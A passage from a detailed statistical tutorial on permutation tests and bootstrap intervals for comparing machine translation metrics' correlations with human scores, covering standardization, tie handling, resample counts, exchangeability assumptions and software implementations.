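Standardizing means subtracting the average of all the scores in a table from each score and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde x_{ij}=\frac{x_{ij}-\bar x}{s_x}$$

This doesn't change the observed difference, because the correlations don't depend on a metric's units, but it matters once a table contains scores from both metrics.

Suppose X runs from 0 to 100 and Y from 0 to 1. Multiplying the invented X scores by 10 and dividing the Y scores by 10 gives these system averages:

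| System | X | Y | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.7 | 8 |
| B | 60 | 0.6 | 7 |
| C | 40 | 0.3 | 5 |
| D | 30 | 0.4 | 4 |

The Pearson correlations are still 1.00 and 0.90, with an observed difference of 0.10. If PERM-SYSTEMS swaps A and B without standardizing, the averages in X<sub>s</sub> become 0.7, 0.6, 40 and 30, which correlate at −0.88 with the human averages. Those in Y<sub>s</sub> become 70, 60, 0.3 and 0.4, which correlate at 0.97. The shuffled difference is −1.85, although the metrics rated A and B identically except for the units. Swapping C and D instead gives +1.85. These differences depend almost entirely on which systems the coin flips picked, so a real advantage of 0.10 cannot stand out among them. After standardization, swapping A and B gives 0.09, which is close to the observed difference, as it should be.

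The problem with PERM-INPUTS is less obvious. After the swap, each system's average combines X's scores, which are in the tens, with the other metric's scores, which are below 1. X's scores therefore almost entirely determine the averages in both shuffled tables. In effect, the test compares X on some inputs with X on the others.

Error metrics give better translations lower scores, so their scores need to have their signs reversed before the first step. Standardization does not do this. If Y in the example were an error measure with scores of 10 − Y, its correlation with the human scores would be −0.90 and the observed difference would be 1.90. Taking the absolute value of each correlation, as some implementations of Williams' test do, would bring the observed difference back to 0.10 but would not correct the shuffled tables. Swapping A and B would still give good systems high scores in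 some cells and low scores in others, and the two tables would correlate with the human averages at only 0.21 and 0.50.

Google's mt-metrics-eval, the toolkit that reproduces official WMT metric results, includes a demonstration metric that does this. It measures how far a translation's length is from the reference's and negates the result.

### Input-level correlation: flipping signs

For input-level correlations, PERM-INPUTS becomes much simpler. Write d<sub>j</sub> for the difference between the two metrics' correlations on input j:

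$$d_j=\operatorname{Corr}(x_{\cdot j},z_{\cdot j})-\operatorname{Corr}(y_{\cdot j},z_{\cdot j})$$

The input-level correlation is an average over inputs, so the observed difference is the average of the d<sub>j</sub>. If the metrics trade all their scores on input j, the two correlations trade places and d<sub>j</sub> becomes −d<sub>j</sub>. The other inputs don't change. A shuffled difference is therefore

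$$\delta_s=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_j d_j$$

where each s<sub>j</sub> is +1 or −1 with probability one half. A program has to compute each correlation only once, and every shuffle after that is a sum. Standardization is also unnecessary here, because each column always holds the scores of a single metric.

Take five inputs with differences of 0.30, 0.10, 0.20, −0.05 and 0.15. They add up to 0.70, for an observed difference of 0.14. Dividing by five doesn't affect the ordering, so it is easier to work with sums. There are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 patterns of signs, and these give the five largest sums:

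| Differences with reversed sign | Sum |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.80 |
| none (the observed data) | 0.70 |
| 0.10 and −0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| −0.05 and 0.15 | 0.50 |

The largest possible sum is 0.80, when all five differences are positive. Two of the 32 patterns give a sum of at least 0.70, so the one-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. The two-sided p-value also counts the two patterns with sums of −0.70 and −0.80, so it is 4/32 = 0.125.

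Flipping signs is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, a difference of +0.30 is as likely as one of −0.30. Similarly, Gao and colleagues state that a permutation test between two systems avoids the normal approximation but needs the differences to be symmetric.

### "Greater than" or "at least"

One of the two patterns that reached 0.70 was the observed data. If only sums strictly greater than 0.70 count, one pattern remains and p is 1/32 = 0.031, so the result changes from not significant to significant at the 5% level.

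The p-value should count the patterns whose sums are at least as large as the observed one, not just those whose sums are larger. Under the null hypothesis, the observed pattern is equally likely to be any of the 32, so it has a 2/32 chance of being among the top two. Counting only larger sums gives p = 0 for the top pattern and p = 0.031 for the next, so the test rejects the null hypothesis for both. When the sums are all different, this makes the false positive rate 6.25%, above the intended limit of 5%. With the "at least" count, the test rejects only for the top pattern, and the rate is 3.1%.

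Deutsch and colleagues' pseudocode adds one to the count only if δ<sub>s</sub> > δ, and their text describes the p-value in the same way. Soft pairwise accuracy requires permutation tests between systems, and in these tests Thompson and colleagues count differences "greater than or equal to" the observed one.

With Pearson's r and hundreds of inputs, exact ties are so rare that it hardly matters whether you count permuted differences equal to the observed one. It does matter for rank-based measures with few systems. When PERM-SYSTEMS runs on the invented tables with system-level Kendall, there are 16 outcomes. Eight give a difference of exactly 0.33, the observed value, and eight give −0.33. Counting differences of at least 0.33 gives p = 0.50. Counting only differences above 0.33 gives p = 0, which looks like overwhelming evidence even though there are only four systems and the metrics disagree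 about a single pair of them.

Larger evaluations have ties too. Pairwise accuracy with 14 systems can take only 92 values, and Thompson and colleagues found that 21 metrics in the 2022 English–German data produced only 11 distinct values. Many shuffles will therefore give exactly the observed difference.

Rounding error can make the test miss ties, even when the code correctly counts permuted differences "at least" as large as the observed one. Computers store most decimals inexactly, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, and two differences that are equal on paper can differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Subtracting a small tolerance, such as 10<sup>−12</sup>, from the observed difference before comparing solves the problem.

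### Adding one

A random sample of shuffles brings a further complication, because it may contain no difference as large as the observed one. Dividing the count by k then gives p = 0, which can't be right, since at least one possible outcome (the observed data) always reaches the observed difference. The usual correction is

$$p=\frac{\text{count}+1}{k+1}$$

which includes the observed data as one more outcome. Under the null hypothesis, the observed difference is then equally likely to take any rank among k + 1 differences, and the false positive rate stays at or below the threshold for any k.

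SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, makes this correction. *Resampling tutorial 2*, a notebook on SciPy's resampling functions, explains that the permutation test first checks whether the number of distinct outcomes is within the requested number of resamples. If so, it goes through each outcome once and gives an exact p-value. Otherwise, it samples at random and adds one to both the count and the total. The notebook's example uses 4,999 resamples, so the total is 5,000.

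The correction makes little difference when the number of resamples, k, is large. With 1,000 resamples and no ties, dividing the plain count by k gives a false positive rate of 5.1% at the 5% threshold. The rate is 5.9% with 100 resamples and 9.5% with 20. Still, the correction is easy to apply and prevents papers from reporting p = 0.

### How many resamples

A p-value from random shuffles is an estimate, and two runs with different random numbers will give slightly different answers. Its standard error is

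$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

For a true p-value of 0.05, this gives:

| Resamples (k) | Standard error | Range covering about 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.007 to 0.093 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.036 to 0.064 |
| 9,999 | 0.002 | 0.046 to 0.054 |
| 100,000 | 0.0007 | 0.049 to 0.051 |

A comment in one of Google's notebooks gives 1,000 shuffles as the minimum for stable results. That is enough when p is 0.3 or 0.001, but not when p is near the 0.05 threshold, because a true p-value of 0.04 will come out above 0.05 in roughly one run out of twenty. Running more shuffles whenever the first estimate falls between about 0.03 and 0.07 takes little compute and makes this error less likely, provided the rule is fixed in advance. Rerunning with new random numbers until the result is significant is a form of cheating.

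More resamples reduce only the noise from the coin flips. They add no information about the metrics, so a test on a small data set is still weak after a million shuffles, even though its p-value is very precise.

Running time is rarely a problem for Pearson or Kendall correlations, but it is for soft pairwise accuracy, which needs a separate permutation test for every pair of systems. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs. Each shuffle of two metrics creates two new tables of scores, and each table needs 91 p-values, so 1,000 shuffles require 182,000. Thompson and colleagues timed SciPy at about 40 milliseconds per p-value on a laptop. At that speed, comparing one pair of metrics takes about two hours, and comparing all 210 pairs among 21 metrics takes more than two weeks.

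Thompson and colleagues made the calculation over a thousand times faster by generating one batch of random swaps and using it for every pair of systems. The code represents a swap as multiplication by +1 or −1, so one matrix multiplication produces each system's contribution to all the shuffled differences. Because the pairs share the same swaps, their p-values are no longer independent. They consider this harmless because soft pairwise accuracy uses the p-values only as rough levels of confidence.

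### The smallest possible p-value

A permutation test can't give a p-value smaller than one divided by the number of possible outcomes. With four inputs, PERM-INPUTS has 16 outcomes, so its p-value can't be below 0.0625 and no result can be significant at the 5% level. A one-sided test needs at least five inputs at that level, and a two-sided test needs at least six.

Most evaluations have more inputs than this, but they usually have far fewer systems than inputs. With six systems, PERM-SYSTEMS has only 64 possible outcomes, so the smallest p-value is 0.016 one-sided and 0.031 two-sided. These are too large to meet the stricter thresholds used for many comparisons. With 14 systems, there are 16,384 outcomes and the limit no longer matters.

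The smallest possible p can be higher when many outcomes tie. On the invented tables, PERM-SYSTEMS has 16 outcomes but only two distinct differences, so p can't fall below 0.50.

When there are few outcomes, it makes sense to go through all of them. Even 16,384 takes little time, and the mirror images cut the work in half. Some larger problems also have exact solutions. With input-level Kendall correlations on 14 systems and no ties, every d<sub>j</sub> is a multiple of 2/91, so the sums can take only a limited number of values. A program can add the inputs one at a time and count how many sign patterns lead to each sum, without listing the patterns. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) develops exact tests for statistics with a suitable structure.

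### Choosing the direction

Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the scores doubles the false positive rate from 5% to 10%, and common software does this by default. When a user compares two metrics with Google's toolkit, the program finds the one with the higher correlation and tests whether it is better. For a table of metrics, it sorts them from best to worst and tests whether each one is better than those below it.

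These p-values are one-sided, so they are correct only if the tester predicted which metric would win before seeing the results. Otherwise, doubling them gives the correct value, because the shuffled differences are symmetric around zero. A reported 0.04 becomes 0.08.

Deutsch and colleagues ran one-sided tests for all combinations of metrics, so they tested each pair in both directions. If two metrics are equally good, each direction has a 5% chance of a false positive. Both directions can't produce one at the same time, so the false positive rate per pair is again 10%. Their correction for multiple comparisons reduces this rate.

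### Swapping pairs of outputs

Tie-calibrated accuracy, a widely used agreement measure, doesn't fit the procedure above. It is the share of output pairs that the metric and the human annotators either rank in the same order or both score as tied. It includes ties because annotators often give two translations of the same sentence exactly the same score. Metrics that give scores with many decimals almost never produce exact ties, so two metric scores count as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold. Each metric gets the threshold that maximizes its accuracy.

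A small example in the test files of Google's toolkit shows the effect. Four outputs have metric scores of 0, 2, 6 and 8 and human scores of 1, 1, 1 and 4. Without a threshold, the metric is right on three of the six pairs, the ones that include the last output. With a threshold of 4, it also correctly ties the first output with the second and the second with the third. It wrongly ties the third with the fourth, but its accuracy rises to four out of six.

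Swapping scores output by output causes problems when small score gaps count as ties. Each shuffled table mixes scores from both metrics, and a gap small enough to be a tie for one metric may be a substantial difference for the other, even after standardization. The program would also have to search for a new tie threshold after every shuffle.

Swapping by pair avoids both problems. Each metric keeps its own threshold, which determines whether it is right or wrong about each pair of outputs, and coin flips then decide which of these results are swapped between the metrics. The toolkit offers pair-level swapping as a separate option that works only with tie-sensitive measures of this kind.

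If every input has the same number of pairs, only the pairs on which exactly one metric is right affect the result. Suppose X alone is right on 60 pairs and Y alone on 40. The p-value is then the probability of at least 60 heads in 100 coin flips, which is 0.028. This calculation treats the pairs as separate units, although they overlap. With 14 systems, for example, each output belongs to 13 pairs.

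### What the software does

The Python library nlpstats and Google's toolkit both include Deutsch and colleagues' method, but their implementations differ from the published pseudocode and from each other.

| | Published pseudocode | nlpstats | mt-metrics-eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units it can swap | outputs | inputs, systems or outputs | scores, or pairs of outputs |
| Shuffles that count | greater than observed | at least the observed | at least the observed |
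| Adds one to count and total | no | no | no |
| Default alternative | one-sided | two-sided | one-sided, higher-scoring metric first |
| Default number of resamples | none given | 9,999 | 1,000 |

The defaults alone can change a conclusion, because nlpstats usually reports about twice the p-value that the toolkit does for the same data. A paper that reports only "we used a permutation test" leaves out whether the test swapped scores by input, system or output, whether it was one-sided, and how many resamples it used.

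nlpstats standardizes all three tables, each over all its cells. Standardizing the human table has no effect on the correlations. The library always samples at random, even for six systems with 64 possible outcomes, and it compares differences without a tolerance for rounding. With its default of 9,999 resamples, adding one would give a round total of 10,000, but the code simply divides the count by 9,999 and can return zero.

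For system-level correlations, the library accepts metric and human scores from different sets of inputs. In an example from its documentation, the metric tables have twice as many columns as the human table. This helps because a metric can score thousands of texts that nobody has time to rate. Users can also supply their own agreement measure, as long as it takes two lists of numbers. That allows pairwise accuracy but not soft pairwise accuracy, which requires the individual scores behind each system's average.

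Google's toolkit labels its standard test PERM-BOTH, but at the system level its command for comparing two metrics runs PERM-SYSTEMS. The command reads a file of scores for each metric, and for a system-level comparison each file contains one score per system, so swapping individual scores swaps whole systems. This test, like Williams' test, doesn't take into account how many inputs were averaged to get each score. The command also prints the p-value from Williams' test next to the one from the permutation test, for Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations.

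Users can check whether any implementation standardizes the scores by multiplying one metric's scores by 100, rerunning the test with the same random seed, and comparing the p-values. If the p-values differ by more than a rounding error, the program isn't standardizing the scores, and the user has to do it before running the test.

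## What the swap assumes and when its p-value misleads

Swap tests assume that equally good metrics are interchangeable, which is not true in general. Two metrics can have the same true correlation with human scores and still differ so much that swapping their scores changes the data in ways chance never would. The p-value is then not a valid test of whether one metric agrees with human judgments better than the other.

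### Equal agreement is not enough

The test requires exchangeability, which Thompson and colleagues define as the joint distribution of the observations staying the same when the labels are permuted. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) call the same condition the randomization hypothesis in *Randomization Inference*, a review of the theory. If it holds, a permutation test keeps its nominal false positive rate for any statistic and any sample size.

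That strong guarantee depends on a strong condition, exchangeability. For PERM-SYSTEMS, it means that a system's row of scores from metric X could just as well have come from metric Y. The two metrics would need the same noise, the same shape of score distribution and the same tendency to misjudge systems. Two metrics can correlate equally well with human judgments without meeting these requirements. Deutsch and colleagues explain exchangeability as the null hypothesis being true whichever way the pair is assigned, which makes equal correlation sound sufficient.

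Standardizing the tables matches only their means and variances. If a language model gives most translations 85, 90 or 95, its standardized scores still cluster at a few values, unlike those of a metric with continuous scores. The variances match over the whole table, but the variances of the system averages can still differ. If Y's scores depend less on the input than X's do, more of Y's variance lies between systems, so its standardized system averages are further apart.

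Suppose four systems have human averages of 8, 7, 5 and 4. Their averages of standardized scores are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 under metric X, and 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4 under metric Y. Both metrics correlate perfectly with the human averages. Swapping the best and worst systems' scores between the metrics gives correlations of 0.98 and 0.95, so the swap creates a difference where there was none. For a system-level test with PERM-SYSTEMS, standardizing each metric's system averages removes this problem.

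No rescaling helps when the metrics make different kinds of errors. Suppose Y is slightly wrong about every system, while X is exactly right about most systems but has a 10% chance of a large error on any given one. We can choose the sizes of the errors so that both metrics have the same true Pearson correlation, say 0.85. With 14 systems, the chance that X makes no errors is 0.9<sup>14</sup>, or 23%. In those samples, the observed arrangement is close to the most extreme of the 16,384 possible ones, so PERM-SYSTEMS gives a highly significant result in favor of X. The false positive rate is therefore at least about 23% instead of 5%. The simulations with occasional outlying points showed that Williams' test has trouble with similar data, and replacing its formula with shuffling does not fix the problem.

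### When only a parameter is equal

Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, study this problem in a simpler setting, where the null hypothesis is that two independent samples come from distributions with equal means. The permutation test is exact if the two distributions are identical, but if only their means are equal, its false positive rate can be far from 5%, and more data may not bring it closer.

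Suppose one group has 20 observations with a standard deviation of 3, another has 80 with a standard deviation of 1, and both have the same true mean. The difference between the two sample averages has variance 9/20 + 1/80 = 0.46. Shuffling pools the observations, which gives both groups a variance of about 2.6, so the shuffled difference has variance 2.6 × (1/20 + 1/80) = 0.16. The test therefore compares the observed difference with a distribution that is much too narrow, and a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects about 25% of the time.

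For means, the problem disappears if the samples are the same size or the variances are equal. Metric comparisons avoid it because they always have one score from each metric per output, which makes the samples the same size. But equal sample sizes don't fix a permutation test of medians, and they may not fix one of correlations, since a correlation isn't a simple mean either.

DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, examine the permutation test of whether a single correlation is zero. It shuffles which x goes with which y, which makes the two variables independent. The null hypothesis says only that they are uncorrelated. With n pairs, √n times the shuffled correlation has a variance of about 1, whereas for the real data the variance is

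$$\tau^2=\frac{E\left[(X-\mu_X)^2(Y-\mu_Y)^2\right]}{\sigma_X^2\,\sigma_Y^2}$$

This can range from zero to infinity, and it is large when the two variables tend to be extreme together. In a simulation with heavy-tailed data of this kind, the false positive rate at the 5% level was 10% with 10 pairs and 29% with 200. The test was too cautious when points were spread evenly around a circle, with a rate that never exceeded 2%.

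Their remedy, called studentizing, is to divide the statistic by an estimate of its standard error and to recompute both for every shuffle. In large samples, the observed and shuffled ratios then follow the same normal distribution if the null hypothesis is true. The test is still exact if the variables are independent. In the heavy-tailed simulation, studentizing lowered the false positive rate from 29% to 7% with 200 pairs, but the rate was still 11% with 50 pairs. The choice of test can reverse a conclusion, as it does for the numbers of sheep and cattle on 19 Australian farms, where the ordinary permutation test gives p = 0.039 and the studentized one gives p = 0.167.

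The mistake also appears in machine learning software. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) shows that FairTest, a tool for finding whether a model treats groups unfairly, invalidly uses the ordinary permutation test to test for correlation. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) extends the remedy to rank correlations. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) takes another approach, using one minus a large-sample p-value as the statistic in the permutation test.

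None of this work covers two correlations that share the same human scores, so its guarantees don't automatically apply to metrics. The principle does suggest what to try. With PERM-SYSTEMS and Pearson's r, one could recompute Williams' t after each shuffle instead of the raw difference. Its standard error assumes normal scores, however. A jackknife standard error, which comes from recomputing the observed difference with each system left out in turn, doesn't need that assumption:

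$$SE^2=\frac{N-1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\delta_{(i)}-\bar\delta\right)^2$$

Here δ<sub>(i)</sub> is the difference between the two metrics' correlations without system i, and δ̄ is the average of these N values.

### Lopsided differences between inputs

For input-level correlations, PERM-INPUTS needs the per-input differences d<sub>j</sub> to be symmetric around zero when the metrics are equally good. They are not symmetric if one metric breaks down on one kind of text. Suppose X beats Y by 0.10 on 90% of inputs but loses by 0.90 on the other 10%, perhaps texts containing tables. The true average difference is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0, so the metrics are equally good. A sample of 10 inputs has a 35% chance of containing no tables, in which case all ten differences are positive and p is 1/1,024. A one-sided test of whether X is better therefore has a false positive rate of 35%, while a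 test of whether Y is better has a rate of only 0.2%.

With 100 inputs, the rate for X drops to about 6%. Ritzwoller and colleagues explain why large samples help. After random sign flips, the average difference has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\delta_s)=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M}d_j^2$$

If the true average difference is zero, the mean squared difference equals the variance of the differences, so the shuffled distribution has the right width even if the differences aren't symmetric. Dividing the average by its standard error (studentizing) doesn't change the p-value, because flipping signs leaves the squares unchanged and the ratio therefore ranks the shuffles in the same order as the plain average.

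The inputs must be independent even when the sample is large. Ten consecutive sentences from one document may all favor the same metric for the same reason. Flipping the signs for all sentences in a document together is safer, if there are enough documents.

### More inputs make the shuffled differences smaller

The most serious problem concerns PERM-BOTH at the system level, and it follows directly from the algorithm. Write D<sub>ij</sub> for the difference between the two metrics' standardized scores on one output. A coin flip either leaves it alone or reverses its sign, so after a shuffle the gap between the two metrics' averages for system i is

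$$g_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}D_{ij}$$

where each s<sub>ij</sub> is +1 or −1. The coin flips are independent, so the variance of this gap is

$$\operatorname{Var}(g_i)=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M}D_{ij}^2=\frac{q_i}{M}$$

where q<sub>i</sub> is the mean squared score difference for that system. If q is 1, which over a whole table means that the metrics' scores correlate at 0.5 across outputs, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.10 with 100 inputs and 0.03 with 1,000.

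Swapping doesn't change the sum of the two scores, so the shuffled averages lie on opposite sides of the midpoint between the original averages, equally far from it. As M grows, both shuffled metrics approach the midpoint between X and Y, and the difference between their correlations shrinks toward zero.

The real metrics don't converge like this. If X overrates a particular system, it will still overrate that system after a thousand more inputs. With 14 systems, the choice of systems will usually have favored one metric by chance, and adding inputs doesn't reduce that advantage. The test compares an observed difference that includes this chance advantage with shuffled differences that don't.

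To put this in terms of correlations, let σ<sub>m</sub> be the standard deviation of the midpoints across systems and r<sub>m</sub> their Pearson correlation with the human averages. If the gaps are small and q is about the same for every system, then

$$\operatorname{SD}(\delta_s)\approx\frac{1}{\sigma_m}\sqrt{\frac{q\,(1-r_m^2)}{N\,M}}$$

The N × M in the denominator is the total number of outputs. On the WMT22 English–German data that is 18,410, although there are only 14 systems. In effect, PERM-BOTH has the same flaw as Williams' test with n set to 18,410.

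In the earlier example of 14 systems, the metrics correlate with human scores at 0.90 and 0.80 and with each other at 0.75, and Williams' test gave p = 0.14. Suppose that q is 1 and that each metric's standardized system averages have a standard deviation of 0.3. The table shows approximate results for PERM-BOTH as only the number of inputs changes. The last column instead assumes that both true correlations are 0.85. In that case, the random choice of the 14 systems would give the difference between the sample correlations a standard deviation of about 0.09.

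| Inputs | SD of the gap for one system | SD of the shuffled difference | One-sided p for a difference of 0.10 | False positive rate for a claim about new systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.056 | 0.04 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.013 | below 0.000001 | 41% |

The exact figures depend on the assumed spread of the systems, but the trend doesn't. As the number of inputs grows, almost any difference between the metrics becomes significant, and which metric comes out ahead is due to chance. The false positive rate therefore approaches 50% for a one-sided test and 100% for a two-sided test.

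The test can also favor the wrong metric. If Y were truly better by 0.01, the one-sided test with 1,000 inputs would still show X as significantly better about 37% of the time. Chung and Romano call the same danger in their setting alarming, because a researcher who rejects the null hypothesis also reports a direction.

Adding more systems hardly reduces the false positive rate, because the chance variation and the width of the shuffled distribution both shrink in proportion to 1/√N. The same calculation for 58 systems and 48 inputs, the dimensions of TAC 2008, gives a false positive rate of 13%.

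Deutsch and colleagues expect conclusions from PERM-BOTH to hold for new systems and new inputs, but the derivation contradicts this for new systems. They also describe the test as swapping systems and then inputs. That version has the same problem, because each s<sub>ij</sub> is then the product of one coin flip for the system and one for the input, and the gap for each system still has variance q<sub>i</sub>/M.

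Two metrics can have identically distributed errors and still not be exchangeable output by output. Suppose each metric reproduces the human scores plus a random bias for each system, drawn from the same distribution for both metrics. Swapping whole rows leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so PERM-SYSTEMS is exact. PERM-BOTH swaps single outputs, which mixes the two metrics' biases within each row, about half from X and half from Y. It is valid only if a metric's errors on different outputs of the same system are unrelated.

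With PERM-INPUTS, the shuffled difference also shrinks as inputs are added, and the gap for each system again has variance q<sub>i</sub>/M. That is appropriate for a claim about the same systems on new inputs, because the chance variation from sampling inputs also shrinks with M. The PERM-INPUTS distribution can be narrower than the PERM-BOTH distribution. If X scores every output for one input higher than Y does, PERM-INPUTS shifts all the systems' scores together, which doesn't affect a correlation, while PERM-BOTH shifts the scores of a random subset of systems, which can. The extra width this gives the PERM-BOTH distribution is unrelated to the choice of systems.

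PERM-SYSTEMS doesn't have this problem. It flips the sign of a system's whole average gap, which approaches a fixed value as M grows. In the example, it would give a p-value between 0.10 and 0.15 for any number of inputs, close to the result of Williams' test.

Studentizing, here dividing each difference by the jackknife standard error above, might repair PERM-BOTH. The shuffled differences and their standard errors would shrink together, so their ratio would keep roughly the same spread. The observed difference of 0.10 would have a standard error of about 0.09, which is far from significant. This is a conjecture from the theory and needs testing on metric data before anyone relies on it.

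### Two metrics in one ranking

PERM-BOTH has another weakness at the input level, because a shuffled column mixes scores from both metrics. Suppose humans rank four outputs for one input in the order A, B, C, D, and both metrics produce the same ranking, but X gives low scores on this input and Y gives high ones.

| Output | X | Y | X after swapping B and D | Y after swapping B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
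| A | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The shuffled tables contain several errors that neither metric made. These errors add noise to the shuffled differences, so the test can miss a real advantage. PERM-INPUTS avoids this by moving the whole column, which keeps each ranking intact. In the example, both correlations would stay at 1.00 in every shuffle.

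PERM-SYSTEMS also mixes the metrics within a column. For either test, standardizing each column separately, instead of the whole table, removes the effect of harsh and generous scoring. This doesn't change the observed difference, because the input-level correlation is computed one column at a time. In the example, the two columns become identical, so swapping no longer causes a problem. Columns in which a metric gives every output the same score need separate treatment because their standard deviation is zero.

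### Measured false positive rates

No published simulation seems to have measured the false positive rates of these three tests for comparing metrics. Deutsch and colleagues measured only power, and a test that rejects too often will look powerful. García-Pérez simulated only formula-based tests.

The closest evidence is in a blog post, R-bloggers' *Randomisation tests comparing dependent correlations*. The post compares how well two cheap dexterity tests for people with prosthetic arms agree with an expensive standard test. The method swaps each patient's two scores at random, which is PERM-SYSTEMS with patients in place of systems. The author recommends it after simulating data with true correlations from 0.1 to 0.9, but the post doesn't report the error rates, and a journal rejected the manuscript.

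The post also explains why the swap should involve the two metrics and not the scores both are compared with. Replacing those scores with a random resample would break their connection with both metrics, so it would test whether both correlations are zero, not whether they are equal.

The evidence is better for permutation tests that compare two systems by their average scores. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) reports that, with 50 search topics, the permutation test had a false positive rate of 5% at the 5% level and 1% at the 1% level. A two-sided bootstrap test was slightly too lenient, with false positive rates of 5.9% and 1.4%.

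Gao and colleagues ran 10,000 trials for each simulated setting. When they combined 20 human-scored inputs with 800 scored only by a metric, the permutation test had false positive rates between 4.8% and 5.1%, while a test based on the normal approximation reached 12.3%. They generated data symmetric around zero, partly because two real systems are rarely exactly equal. The results therefore confirm that sign flipping works when its assumption holds, but they don't show how it behaves when the assumption fails.

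Both studies use the average of one difference per input as the statistic. PERM-INPUTS with an input-level correlation has the same form, so some of this reassurance applies to it. The reassurance does not apply to a system-level correlation computed from 14 averages, or to PERM-BOTH.

### Which test fits which claim

| Claim | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| X is better for these systems on new inputs | PERM-INPUTS | unreliable with few inputs and lopsided differences |
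| X is better for new systems on these inputs | PERM-SYSTEMS, or Williams' test if the averages are roughly normal | unreliable if a metric badly misjudges an occasional system |
| X is better for new systems and new inputs | none of the three exactly; PERM-SYSTEMS comes closest when inputs are plentiful | misses luck with the inputs that affects many systems in the same way |

PERM-SYSTEMS is a reasonable choice for the broadest claim because it accounts for some of the uncertainty about inputs. If a few unlucky inputs make X's average for one system too high, that error is part of the system's gap, and the test treats it like any other error. The test misses only input effects shared across systems, such as when the test set is full of legal texts on which X judges every system well. With more than a thousand varied inputs and 14 systems, those effects are usually the smaller source of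 uncertainty. A bootstrap that redraws both systems and inputs addresses the broadest claim more directly.

Published comparisons often support conclusions only about the systems they tested. Thompson and colleagues used PERM-INPUTS on data sets with 12 to 15 systems, and Gao and colleagues used it on data sets with 11 to 17. On the WMT22 English–German data, which had 14 systems, Gao and colleagues found significant differences in system-level Pearson correlation for 355 of 465 pairs of metrics. Those results don't show that the better metric in a pair would also be better on next year's systems.

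Running both PERM-INPUTS and PERM-SYSTEMS takes little compute and makes the distinction clear. If PERM-INPUTS gives p = 0.001 and PERM-SYSTEMS gives p = 0.20, X's lead on these systems is unlikely to be due to the choice of test set, but it could easily be due to the choice of systems. Those results support recommending X for the systems tested, but recommending it for others would require testing more systems.

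## Bootstrap intervals for a correlation and for a difference

Unlike a permutation test, the bootstrap estimates how much the observed difference would vary from one data set to another. It creates new data sets by drawing rows or columns of the score tables at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Every score stays with the metric that produced it, so the scores don't have to be exchangeable between metrics or standardized.

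### Redrawing systems, inputs or both

Deutsch and colleagues describe three versions of the bootstrap. BOOT-SYSTEMS draws N systems and keeps all their scores. BOOT-INPUTS draws M inputs and keeps every system's scores on them. BOOT-BOTH draws N systems and M inputs and keeps the drawn systems' scores on the drawn inputs. They correspond to claims about new systems, new inputs, and both, respectively. Thompson and colleagues used the inputs-only version to compare intervals for pairwise accuracy and soft pairwise accuracy.

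An interval for the difference between two metrics takes five steps:

1. Draw a list of N systems and a list of M inputs with replacement.
2. Use the same two lists to build new tables X<sub>s</sub>, Y<sub>s</sub> and Z<sub>s</sub>.
3. Compute δ<sub>s</sub> = r(X<sub>s</sub>,Z<sub>s</sub>) − r(Y<sub>s</sub>,Z<sub>s</sub>).
4. Repeat the first three steps k times, with new lists each time.
5. Sort the k differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

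For a single correlation, leave out Y and sort the values of r(X<sub>s</sub>,Z<sub>s</sub>). For BOOT-SYSTEMS or BOOT-INPUTS, draw only one of the two lists.

Suppose the first draw from the invented tables gives systems A, C, C and D and inputs 1, 3 and 3. System C's score on input 3 then appears four times, because both its row and its column appear twice. The system averages are:

| System drawn | X | Y | Human |
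|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.67 | 7.67 | 8.33 |
| C | 3.33 | 2.67 | 5.00 |
| C | 3.33 | 2.67 | 5.00 |
| D | 3.33 | 4.33 | 4.00 |

The Pearson correlations with the human averages are 0.97 for X and 0.83 for Y, so this resample adds a difference of 0.14 to the list.

A bootstrap interval for the difference must use the same resampled systems for both metrics. If each metric had its own samples, one might get the easy systems and the other the hard ones, and the sampling error they share would no longer cancel. For two metrics whose correlations with human judgments are themselves correlated at c = 0.87 across samples, resampling separately would make the interval almost three times as wide as it should be.

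Percentiles near the ends of the list are noisier than those near the middle. With 1,000 resamples, the intended 2.5th percentile could easily be between the 1.5th and the 3.5th. With 10,000, the range is about 2.2 to 2.8.

### What an interval adds to a p-value

Two comparisons can both be non-significant for different reasons. An interval from −0.01 to 0.01 shows that any difference between the metrics is too small to matter, while one from −0.30 to 0.35 shows only that the data set was too small to tell. An interval from 0.001 to 0.004 is significant, but few people would switch metrics for such a small gain.

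The interval also works as a two-sided test at the 5% level, which rejects the null hypothesis when the 95% interval excludes zero. This test, called the paired bootstrap test, rejected the null hypothesis less often than PERM-BOTH in Deutsch and colleagues' experiments.

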